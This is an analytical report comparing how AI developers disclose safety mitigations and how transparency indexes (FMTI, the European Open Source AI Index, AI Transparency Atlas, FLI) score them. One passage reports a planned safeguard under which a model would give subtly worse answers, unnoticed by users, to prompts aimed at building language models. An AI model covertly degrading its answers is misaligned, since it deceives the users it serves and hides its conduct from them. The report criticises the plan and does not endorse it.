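Information security was the most common category, with 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects with 256 and harmful bias with 183. These counts come from a keyword search, which can't distinguish a test from a passing mention. The count of 256 seems high for weapons risks, and some of the matches may come from words that have other uses. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections often amounted to disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no mention of a test or a way the model had failed.

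The number of safety words in a card depended mostly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, while cards for Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few. When the researchers converted the text of each card into a list of numbers representing its meaning, cards from the same developer tended to cluster together. This is partly to be expected, since companies reuse their own templates. It also means that the sample holds far fewer than 500 independent decisions about what to disclose, with Qwen alone accounting for 96 of the models.

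A model's popularity made no visible difference to how many such words its card contained. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in several kinds of regression (R² < 0.01). Documentation for DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's open-weight models ranged from sparse to extensive. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand doesn't produce better documentation, and they want mandatory minimum disclosure. The finding supports their conclusion for widely used models. But the sample included only the 500 most popular models, so the study can't establish whether these have better cards than the hundreds of thousands that hardly anyone downloads.

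Information also gets lost between documents. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, so someone who downloads a model may never learn that the policy exists. The standard open-source licences on most Qwen models also legally allow few such restrictions on use. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" with fixed fields for the models that influenced the one described, the source of its safety training, and tests that others can run. Most of the cards in the earlier comparison leave the source of the safety training unclear.

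### Why developers leave things out

Developers withhold some details of their safety measures partly because of competition. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it cited both the competitive landscape and safety as reasons for withholding the training method. A refusal dataset is expensive to make, and a rival could use a good description to copy it. Privacy is another reason, and it prevents OpenAI from releasing the user conversations behind its most realistic tests.

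Secrecy can also keep a test useful. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts the outcomes of biology experiments. OpenAI built it from 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have learned the answers from published work. Bio-Probe measures ability, but tests of safeguards can also lose their value if a company publishes its attack prompts, because the next model may be trained on them. Publishing exactly what triggers a filter would also help attackers.

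These reasons don't explain every omission. Publishing the approximate number of refusal examples, the false alarm rate, or a list of changes since the last card would help an attacker very little and reveal nothing about any user. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest a simpler motive in their own field, the fear that candid figures will bring criticism or legal liability.

The Fable 5 card shows why a company might worry about disclosing a safeguard. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that it planned to make answers subtly worse when a prompt seemed to aim at building advanced language models. Users could not have noticed this by themselves. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the outcry, in which the researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Within two days Anthropic had revised the card and noted that the earlier text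 described an initial version of the safeguard. Anthropic took more criticism for disclosing the measure than it would have for leaving it out of the card, at least until someone discovered it.

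## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores mitigations

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) turns what companies disclose about their models into a score out of 100. (A foundation model is a large, general model that many products can build on, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.) Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions:

| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Average | Highest |
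|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the index team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but the team rewrote most of them for 2025. In July 2026 the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), listed no newer edition, so the latest scores still cover models that companies offered in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

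### From a disclosure to a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores companies on 100 indicators in three groups. "Upstream" (34 indicators) covers the data, computing and labour that go into a model, "model" (30) covers the model itself and its release, and "downstream" (36) covers its use. A company gets either one point or none for each indicator. Each indicator consists of a question, notes on what earns the point, and an invented example of a good answer.

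The team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report answering all 100 questions about their flagship model: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. The team itself wrote the reports for six others it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

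For the six reports it wrote, the team used only what the companies had published. An AI agent built on Claude 4 searched the same material. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, so the researchers checked everything it found and set all the scores themselves.

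Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent and settled the other 138 by discussion. About 60 percent of the final scores were zeros. Two people scoring at random in that proportion would agree about 52 percent of the time, so 89.4 percent is good agreement.

Finally, every company saw its draft scores and could object, correct a mistake or disclose something new. This raised scores by 9.71 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The average probably covers only seven of the 13 companies, since a total gain of 68 points divided by seven is 9.71 and no whole number divided by 13 rounds to that. The gain is large given that most companies ended up with fewer than 50 points.

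### The five indicators for mitigations in the model

Five of the 30 model indicators concern mitigations. The scoring notes define post-training mitigations as interventions during the post-training phase that make the model's risks less likely or less severe, and they allow for developers using different names for the same thing. A developer can earn each point in two ways:

| Indicator | Disclosure that earns the point | Alternative that also earns it |
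|---|---|---|
| Mitigations taxonomy | A complete list of the post-training mitigations that the developer considered, including any that it left out of the final model | A statement that the developer does not reduce risk in this way |
| Mitigations mapped to risks | The main risk that each mitigation targets, for all of them, even if some also help with other risks | A statement that the developer does not mitigate risk |
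| Mitigations efficacy | Results of the developer's risk tests before and after post-training mitigations | A statement that the developer does not reduce risk in this way |
| External reproducibility | Open-source code, with prompts, that lets outsiders reproduce the results of every mitigation test (it can differ from the code used internally) | A statement that the developer does not mitigate risk |
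| Model theft prevention | Specific steps that protect the weights from unauthorised copying or release, such as encryption, key management or audits of suspicious queries | A statement that the developer takes no such steps |

A company could therefore score five out of five by stating publicly that it does nothing to make its model safe or to protect the weights. This is consistent with an index of transparency, because customers who read the statement would know that these protections were missing.

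The notes also require very little detail about how a measure works. In the invented example for the taxonomy, the developer names supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with human feedback and says it uses no other methods. The Olmo 3 report is far more specific about its safety data, but a company that disclosed that much would get the same single point as one that disclosed only what the example does. The index doesn't score Olmo 3's maker, the Allen Institute for AI, because it covers only companies.

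The example for efficacy is more demanding. It gives attack success rates on HarmBench, the public set of harmful prompts, for five kinds of risk:

| Risk | Before mitigations | After mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 80% | 2% |
| Harassment | 91% | 1% |
| Computer security | 56% | 10% |
| Bioweapons | 62% | 12% |
| Personal information | 52% | 2% |

A comparison like this is central to any sound efficacy test, but the notes don't require developers to disclose the number of attempts, the grader or the margin of error. None of the 100 indicators requires a rate of needless refusals, so a developer could earn the point with a model that refused every request.

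Because the definition covers only post-training, removing dangerous documents from the pretraining data doesn't count as a mitigation. It falls under the upstream indicators on data processing, where the example answers include removing toxic data. A developer that relied mostly on filtering its data could describe the filter thoroughly and still earn no points on these five indicators.

### What changed from 2023 and 2024

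The first two editions had indicators for whether a developer described its mitigations and whether it demonstrated them. The 2025 edition replaced these with indicators for whether the developer lists all its mitigations and whether it maps them to risks, and added the indicator on model theft. The team also clarified that "reproducible" means the developer has to release both code and prompts.

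The indicators on capabilities best illustrate why the wording became stricter. The old notes gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so a company could earn it with phrases as vague as "text generation". The new notes require a list of the abilities the developer specifically trained for. A list of mitigations is similarly more useful than a description because a reader can check whether it omits a particular risk.

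Another five indicators, in the downstream group, concern protections around the model and help for those who build on it:

- **Internal product and service mitigations:** the methods that protect the developer's own products against jailbreaks, prompt injection and malicious requests, such as filters or monitoring.
- **External developer mitigations:** tools or advice that help other developers protect products built on the model.
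- **Enterprise mitigations:** extra protections for large customers, such as privacy controls, detailed logs or custom filters.
- **Detection of machine-generated content:** any method for recognising the model's output, such as a watermark.
- **Documentation for responsible use:** guidance for developers who build on the model.

Here too, a company can earn each point by stating that it has no such mitigation. Anthropic earned the detection point by acknowledging that it doesn't watermark text. None of the five points requires a test result. The five also cover more than most safety researchers would call mitigations. Anthropic earned the enterprise point for features such as single sign-on, audit logs and data retention controls, which protect a business customer's information but don't make any answer less harmful.

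### Claude 4 as an example

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* contains every score for Claude 4, with the evidence and the reasoning. Much of the evidence concerns ASL-3, Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards that it introduced with Claude Opus 4. For the five model indicators:

| Indicator | What Anthropic had disclosed | Score | The index team's justification |
|---|---|---|---|
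| Taxonomy | Training with human feedback and written principles, training against prompt injection, classifiers on prompts and answers, action against accounts | 1 | "The post-training mitigations implemented when developing the model are disclosed." |
| Mapping | The same passages, many of which name the risk next to the measure | 1 | Anthropic "discloses how the post-training mitigations map onto the taxonomy of risks" |
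| Efficacy | Results with and without safeguards for harmful requests, prompt injection and malicious coding | 1 | Results "before and after the majority of the post-training mitigations are applied" |
| Reproducibility | The names of some public benchmarks, but no code or prompts for its private tests | 0 | Anthropic "does not disclose the code and prompts" |
| Theft prevention | Limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, access controls, monitoring | 1 | "The developer discloses their model-theft prevention measures." |

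The highest score any company got was four out of five. The efficacy point has the most substantial evidence behind it. For example, Anthropic reported that its ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer to the biology prompts in one test and brought the share of harmless responses across all subjects to 98.76 percent.

But those safeguards are mostly classifiers that run alongside the model. They hardly count as post-training interventions under the index's definition, and they overlap with the downstream indicator for protections in the developer's products, where Anthropic also got a point. A reader who sees only the model-mitigation score might assume that Anthropic had measured how well it taught Claude to refuse.

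The scorers noticed a gap and gave the point anyway. Anthropic had some measures against chemical risks but ran no chemical tests of its own, relying partly on work by the British and American government institutes. OpenAI's case is similar. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company listed three mitigations for o3:

- training to put the system's instructions above a developer's or a user's, as protection against jailbreaks
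- training to refuse to identify people in pictures
- training to refuse dangerous biology requests

The developer had compared a version of the model without refusals to the launch version on biology and computer security tests. The scorers awarded the efficacy point because this comparison showed the combined effect of refusals and monitoring, though they acknowledged that it did not evaluate the training on instructions or the refusals about pictures.

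Each indicator is worth a single point, so scorers have to round incomplete answers up or down, and they didn't always round the same way. Anthropic lost the data processing point partly because it wrote that it used several methods "including deduplication and classification", and the word "including" left open whether the list was complete. The notes on mitigations also require a complete list, but the scorers gave Anthropic that point without objecting to the phrase "a variety of techniques including human feedback" in the evidence. For basic model properties, Anthropic disclosed what kinds of input and output Claude handles but not its size or architecture, and didn't get the point. Anthropic asked the team to either award it or split the indicator into parts. Splitting seems reasonable for the efficacy indicator too.

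Anthropic also argued that the reproducibility indicator repeats an earlier one, because the company tests mitigations by rerunning its risk tests. The team kept the indicators separate. As a result, a company that keeps its test code private can lose a point each for its capability, risk and mitigation tests. Anthropic said it keeps its code private because some tests contain dangerous information and because published tests could end up in the training data of later models.

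### Results across 13 companies

Eight companies disclosed a list of mitigations. Five of them also connected the mitigations to risks, and only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence that their mitigations work. No company released everything that outsiders would need to reproduce its mitigation tests. Eight companies disclosed how they prevent model theft. Together, these disclosures earned 24 of 65 points (37 percent), compared with 49 of 65 (75 percent) for the downstream mitigations.

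| Company and model | Total score | Model mitigations (of 5) | Downstream mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 4 | 5 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 2 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 4 | 5 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 2 | 5 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 0 | 4 |
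| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The difference between 37 and 75 percent is due in large part to what each set of indicators requires. Guidance for customers is easy to publish and makes a product easier to sell. Testing a safety measure takes work, and the results can be embarrassing. Wan, Klyman and colleagues similarly suggest that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities because good capability scores attract customers, while a published risk can expose the company to lawsuits.

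Theft prevention is the only indicator in the model mitigations set that doesn't concern how a model answers people. Excluding it, the companies earned 16 of 52 points, or 31 percent. Mistral's only point in the set was for theft prevention, so it scored on model mitigations without publishing an adequate list of its mitigations.

The index's website reports that companies releasing their weights outscore the others in all three groups of indicators. They score lower on model mitigations, however, where the five open-weight developers earned 8 of 25 points (32 percent) and the other eight developers earned 16 of 40 (40 percent). IBM and AI21 Labs account for seven of the open-weight group's eight points. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which the team considers the most prominent open-weight developers, earned one point between them, for DeepSeek's list. Missing disclosure is a particular problem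 for open-weight models because downloaded weights don't include the developer's filters.

The theft indicator is a poor fit for these companies because they have already put their model weights online, leaving little to steal. They could still have earned the point by stating in one sentence that they take no measures against theft.

No company earned the reproducibility point, including IBM, the only one to release a reproducible risk evaluation. Even if OpenAI released its code and prompts, outsiders could repeat only the "after" half of its before-and-after comparison, because the version without refusals is not public.

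### Every indicator counts the same

The index gives the same credit for evidence that a safety measure works as for naming a web crawler and explaining how to block it. The ten mitigation indicators make up a tenth of the total score, so the total is a poor guide to what a company discloses about safety. Writer scored more than twice as high as OpenAI overall but half as high on model mitigations. IBM would still have come first by 19 points if it had disclosed nothing about model mitigations.

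Unequal weights would also be a problem, because someone would have to decide how many disclosures about water use equal one about jailbreaks. A copyright lawyer, a climate researcher and a biosecurity expert would give different answers. The index publishes each company's score on every indicator, so readers can choose their own weights. Someone who cares only about mitigations can add up the ten relevant points and find Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tied on nine. This is a good defence of the method, though it doesn't help people who see only the overall score.

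In the comments in its report, Anthropic made a different complaint, that some indicators have little to do with responsible behaviour. It wrote that disclosing the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible", and it questioned how the number of customers with early access is relevant to how responsibly it acts. The FMTI measures whether outsiders can find something out, so this objection is less serious than it would be for an index of responsibility. For example, a musician may want to know whether a company licensed her songs, even if disclosing this doesn't make the model safer.

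Wan, Klyman and colleagues respond more directly to the worry that disclosure helps attackers, arguing that the theft indicator requires too little detail to cause much harm. They point out that Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough to earn that point, even though both companies cite security when they withhold other information.

### Points for effort

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points on the index, while the six whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25. On model mitigations, the first group earned 18 of 35 possible points and the second earned 6 of 30. Anthropic earned four of those six points.

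Part of the gap arises because companies can earn points by disclosing new information in their reports, while the team can only use public information it can find. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The effect is strongest for the upstream indicators. On 59 percent of them, only companies that wrote their own reports scored. The figure is 17 percent for the model indicators, which include the five on mitigations.

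The companies that took part may also be more open in general. The team compared scores on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone can find, such as the weights or a change log. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 and the others 3.5. All 13 companies earned the points for a change log and terms of use, which makes the two groups look more alike. On the other four indicators the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, a ratio of 1.7, compared with about 2.2 across all 100 indicators. General openness could therefore explain much of the gap, though four indicators are too few to estimate how much.

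The index is partly meant to reward effort. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights, 11 had by the end of 2024 published nothing about how they did so, according to an earlier study. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index now disclose this, in some cases because they were asked to for the index.

But the index partly rewards skill at answering its questions. The team gave companies example answers for the first time in 2025, and nearly all of IBM's answers follow their format. Two Stanford centres that house the index also have partnerships with IBM and Google. The team discloses these partnerships and says they did not influence the results. Readers can check this claim against the published justifications. IBM leads the second-placed company by 23 points, far more than a few generous scoring decisions could explain.

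Changes in companies' reporting effort also make scores harder to compare over time. In 2024, 74 percent of the companies the team contacted submitted reports, compared with 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic, which worked extensively with the team on its draft scores, lost five points, while Mistral lost 37.

### Why the average fell

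The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 is the most quoted result, but it exaggerates how much any one company changed, because the indicators and the set of companies scored also changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team derived another 36 from old ones, often with stricter wording, and 55 are new.

The effect of changing the companies can be worked out roughly. Nine companies appear in both editions. Wan, Klyman and colleagues give the change for eight of them, and the ninth, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than ten points:

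| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | about 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

About three points of the fall come from companies that left the index and about eight from the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5. The companies scored both times fell by only five or six points on average. Even that smaller fall reflects a mix of harder questions, less participation and less disclosure, and results varied widely between companies. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, despite the harder questions, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, OpenAI and Meta were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025.

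To separate less disclosure from harder questions, the team compared what companies had written about the same subject in both years:

| Company and subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, provider of computing | Microsoft Azure | Not disclosed |
| Meta, training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
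| Mistral, open weights | Yes, for Mistral 7B | No, for Medium 3 |

Stricter wording can't explain why OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. The Mistral row is weaker evidence of a change in openness, because the index scores one flagship model per company and Mistral's flagship was now a different, closed model. A company with a closed flagship would lose the point even if it kept releasing smaller models openly.

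Two of the regressions concern safety directly. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained that it used automated classifiers and human reviewers to find violations of its usage policies, and that users who kept breaking the rules could get a warning, a suspension or a ban. The team found far less about enforcement in the o3 card, which mentions, for example, that the model can refuse to use the image generator when a prompt may break the rules. OpenAI may well have enforced its policies just as strictly for o3, but readers can't tell from the o3 card.

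Meta's disclosure declined more. Its Llama 2 report listed three categories of risky content (crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice) and described its safety training in detail. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and the team found no comparable list of categories elsewhere. Meta also stopped describing the stages of training, the purpose of each stage and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data. Llama 4 scored zero out of five on model mitigations, although Meta wrote its own report for the index and could have earned the first point by listing all the mitigations it had used.

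## Other scoring schemes, and what a score can show

In 2023 the FMTI team ranked Meta, which had recently released Llama 2, among the most transparent companies it scored. A year later two researchers at Radboud University compared 40 text generators whose makers called them open, and placed Llama 2 in the lower part of their table. Meta had described its training at length, which earns points on the FMTI, but it had released little apart from the weights, and the Radboud researchers mostly counted what outsiders can obtain and inspect.

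### Openness checklists

The Dutch project began when Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, assessed 15 instruction-tuned text generators from projects that aimed to be open. They left out Google's Bard as too secretive and Microsoft's Bing because it only passed requests to an OpenAI model. They judged each project open, partial or closed on 13 features:

- **Availability:** source code, data and weights for the base model, data and weights for the model after training with human feedback
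- **Documentation:** licence, code, architecture, preprint, peer-reviewed paper, data sheet
- **Access:** a software package, an API

Many projects at the time released an instruction-tuned model built on someone else's base model, so a single question about "the training data" would have mixed the base model's data with the instruction data. Liesenfeld and colleagues also considered the instruction data especially important, partly because of the human labour that goes into it. At most half of the projects shared it.

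This feature is also the most informative about safety. A developer that publishes all its instruction data also publishes its refusals, so anyone can count them, as with Olmo 3. But a developer whose public data contains no refusals gets the same mark.

In a larger survey, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, used 14 dimensions and added up the marks:

openness = Σᵢ sᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 for open, 0.5 for partial and 0 for closed

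The paper illustrates the method by comparing Meta's Llama 2 with BloomZ, a model from a large scientific collaboration. BloomZ's instruction data is a public collection of prompts. Meta has not released its own instruction data, which consists of over a million human comparisons. Meta describes its safety training in detail, but this counts mainly towards the score for the preprint, one of 14 dimensions.

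Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weight every dimension equally for simplicity, but suggest giving more weight to instruction data when someone needs to know how a developer tuned a model. They warn that companies will lobby for whichever dimensions are easiest to satisfy. Their main example is releasing a model's weights under the label "open source" while keeping the data and methods private, which they call open-washing.

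The project is now the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced in February 2025 as a more usable replacement for an enormous table. By August 27, 2026 it had 123 entries, including models for images, code, video and audio. It covers systems that their makers describe or market as open, so Claude isn't in it. The index's *main-database* sets out the criteria for each mark. For example, for the data behind the model that people use, a developer gets "open" for disclosing all sources, "partial" for some and "closed" for none. Every judgement can carry a link to the evidence, and anyone can propose a correction.

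YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, ranks first, and Olmo 3 ranks fourth. Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, ranks last. Proton advertised Lumo's code as fully open source, but Dingemanse (2025) points out that the company did not disclose which language models Lumo ran on.

The ranking is very different from the FMTI's. IBM's Granite scored 95 out of 100 on the FMTI and DeepSeek R1 scored 32, but here Granite is 71st, five places below R1. The Granite versions differ, with 3.3 on the FMTI and 4.0 here. Small gaps in rank mean little because 14 dimensions with three levels each allow only 29 different totals under the 2024 formula, so many of the 123 entries would tie.

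A model's rank can also change even if the model stays the same. In the European Open Source AI Index, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked 28th of 120 entries on December 26, 2025, and 74th of 123 eight months later. Three additional entries can't explain a fall of 46 places, so the maintainers probably revised their judgements, and ties may have made the fall look larger.

None of the 14 dimensions covers safety mitigations. The closest is the API dimension, where the maintainers also collect information about system prompts. The 2024 survey had a dimension for whether developers of image generators documented how they screened prompts, but no equivalent for text generators.

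### Weighted documentation scores

The openness checklist and the FMTI both count every item equally. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, give more weight to information about safety, arguing that equal weights hide the gaps that matter most to regulators. They built their framework from the European Union's documentation requirements, the FMTI and the headings they found in existing model cards:

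| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% |
| Critical risk (weapons, hacking, manipulation, child safety, privacy) | 20% |
| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

Safety mitigations count for 4 percent of the score, as much as a description of the model's architecture, so a developer could disclose nothing about its mitigations and still score 96 percent. The weights are supposed to reflect the importance of each kind of disclosure, but Mamirov and colleagues give no specific reason for this one.

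A low weight has some justification, because a developer can write "we use refusal training and filters" in a minute, while a jailbreak test takes work and may turn out badly. The framework does reward evidence about what mitigations achieve, since test results on jailbreaks and disallowed content are worth 4 points each. But a developer can earn those points with results for the finished product alone, and can explain which measures produced those results only in the 4 percent section.

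The scoring is automatic. For each item, such as jailbreaks, a program writes search queries and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models read the passages and label the disclosure "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The FMTI relies on human scorers.

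Majority voting works best when the judges make different mistakes. If each of the three judges is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in at least 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent, of cases. But all three read the same search results. If the search misses a document, all three will label the item "absent", and adding more judges won't help. This can happen, since the FMTI team's AI search agent missed information that people had found. Mamirov and colleagues ran their program on many types of model but report no comparison with human scorers. They also don't explain how many points "mentioned" earns or what happens when the three judges choose three different labels.

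They report that xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta reached about 80 percent, while most providers fell below 60. The largest losses came from three items worth 4 points each:

| Item | Points lost across 50 models | Share of the 200 available |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour | 148 | 74% |
| Hallucinations | 124 | 62% |
| Child safety evaluations | 116 | 58% |

The last column is more useful because total losses depend on the weights. Documentation of refusals is worth 1 point, so its total loss could not exceed 50 points even if every developer omitted it.

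The results for xAI and Meta are hard to reconcile with their FMTI scores of 14 and 31. Timing may explain part of the difference for xAI, because the FMTI team scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed a November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1. It explains less for Meta, because both projects looked at Llama 4. The FMTI has many indicators on labour, computing, data sources and the effects of use, where Meta disclosed little. Its scorers also look for specific facts, whereas a language model judging whether a passage is "detailed" may apply a looser standard.

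Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers could try to raise their scores by concentrating on the heavily weighted sections. They expect the three judges to detect superficial text. The judges would probably catch an empty heading, but a fluent page with no usable numbers would be harder to detect because model graders are biased towards long and tidy text.

### Grades from a panel of experts

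The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly companies behave. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, arranged under 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators)
- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
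- existential safety (4)
- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10)

Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so that reviewers could emphasise what they considered most important.

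This freedom can change a grade a lot. Suppose a company deserves a B (3.0) for its benchmark results and an F (0) for its record of incidents. A reviewer who gives the benchmarks 80 percent of the weight would give the company 2.4, and one who gives them 20 percent would give it 0.6. The average is 1.5, a D+, which neither reviewer would have chosen. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the experts agreed on each domain. The FMTI team, by contrast, published how often its scorers agreed.

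The grades mix disclosure with performance. Under current harms, reviewers see benchmark results, including HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, along with lawsuits, safety incidents and military contracts. Under information sharing they mostly see what a company has published, promised or supported:

| Company | Information sharing | System prompts published? | Specification of intended behaviour published? | Weights of leading model |
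|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Yes | Yes | Private |
| OpenAI | B− | No | Yes | Private |
| Google DeepMind | B− | No | No | Private |
| Meta | D+ | No | No, but promised | Private |
| Z.ai | D | No | No | Released |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | No | No | Private |
| xAI | D | Some | No | Private |
| DeepSeek | D− | No | No | Released |
| Mistral | D− | No | No | Released |

A published system prompt is useful evidence about a mitigation, since the claude.ai prompt alone greatly reduced harmful answers in Anthropic's own test of Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's published prompts omit the descriptions of the model's tools and don't apply to customers who use the API.

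Google DeepMind got the same grade as OpenAI without publishing either kind of document, so other indicators must have counted heavily. Only two of the ten indicators concern technical documents. Five concern whether a company joined voluntary schemes, including answering FLI's own survey and endorsing an FLI-associated statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The rest concern incident reports, public warnings about extreme risks and positions on legislation. None of the ten covers which mitigations a developer trained into its model or how well they work, so a company could describe its refusal training fully and still get a poor grade for information sharing.

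A company's location also matters. One indicator records reports submitted under a G7 scheme, and FLI notes that the three Chinese companies aren't based in a G7 country. FLI also gave reviewers a guide to Chinese law, because Chinese companies tend to follow regulations and official standards, whereas American ones tend to make voluntary promises. It allowed reviewers to take this into account but didn't require it.

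Five companies answered FLI's survey, and they have the five highest overall scores: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, by only 0.88 to 0.87. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers gave other reasons for xAI's low grades, including sexualised images of real people made with Grok, so the missing survey is at most part of the explanation. Still, companies that wrote their own reports also scored much higher on the FMTI.

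#### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

FLI's "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" is the indicator closest to the safety of open-weight models. FLI distinguishes fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, where safety filters can stay active, from releasing the weights, after which users can change anything. It records that Anthropic and Google offer hosted fine-tuning of some models with mitigations in place, and that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released the weights of their leading models without tamper-resistant safeguards. Meta, Alibaba and xAI keep their leading models private but have released the weights of others, also without such safeguards.

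These entries describe release decisions. They include no test of how many refusals remain after fine-tuning, so a weak hosted service could look the same as a strong one. FLI also assumes that a company that publishes nothing about fine-tuning or weights doesn't offer public access to them. It therefore counts silence as protection, whereas the FMTI gives no credit for it. FLI's assumption is sensible for a safety index, because nobody can download weights that a company never posted, but it would make no sense in a transparency index.

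Releasing weights also raises a model's score in the European Open Source AI Index but lowers the developer's standing on this FLI indicator. Both effects are justified, since open weights let researchers examine a model and let anyone remove its refusals. The effect on the overall FLI score is small, though. If reviewers weighted all nine indicators for current harms equally, this one would make up 1/54 of that score, or just under 2 percent.

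#### Rubrics for safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing severe risks, and it usually sets the levels of model ability at which the company will add safeguards or stop. The nonprofit SaferAI rates these plans on how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for its own safety frameworks domain but leaves the grading to its panel. Anthropic got the highest grade in that domain, a B−. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have published no framework, got an F.

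In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed another rubric, which grades companies' safety frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, with 21 indicators in total. The criteria include whether a framework would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it, and whether outsiders could tell that the company was following it. But a framework is only a plan, and a company with an excellent one can still have a filter that lets harmful content through. In 2026, the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, published a report on documenting the impacts of models once people use them.

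### The same disclosure under four schemes

Suppose a company publishes a closed chat model with a short model card. On safety, the card states only that the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and put a filter on its answers, and that these measures together reduced harmful answers on an internal test from 12 to 2 percent. The company doesn't release the test prompts. The table gives likely scores for these statements alone, without anything the company might disclose on other subjects:

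| Scheme | Likely result | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| FMTI | 3 of 100 points | A list of mitigations, a result before and after, a protection in the product |
| Openness checklist | At most 0.5 of 14 | A partial model card |
| AI Transparency Atlas | 4.5 to 9 of 100 | Risk mitigations, disallowed content, refusals |
| FLI AI Safety Index | No separate score | Reviewers may consider it along with everything else |

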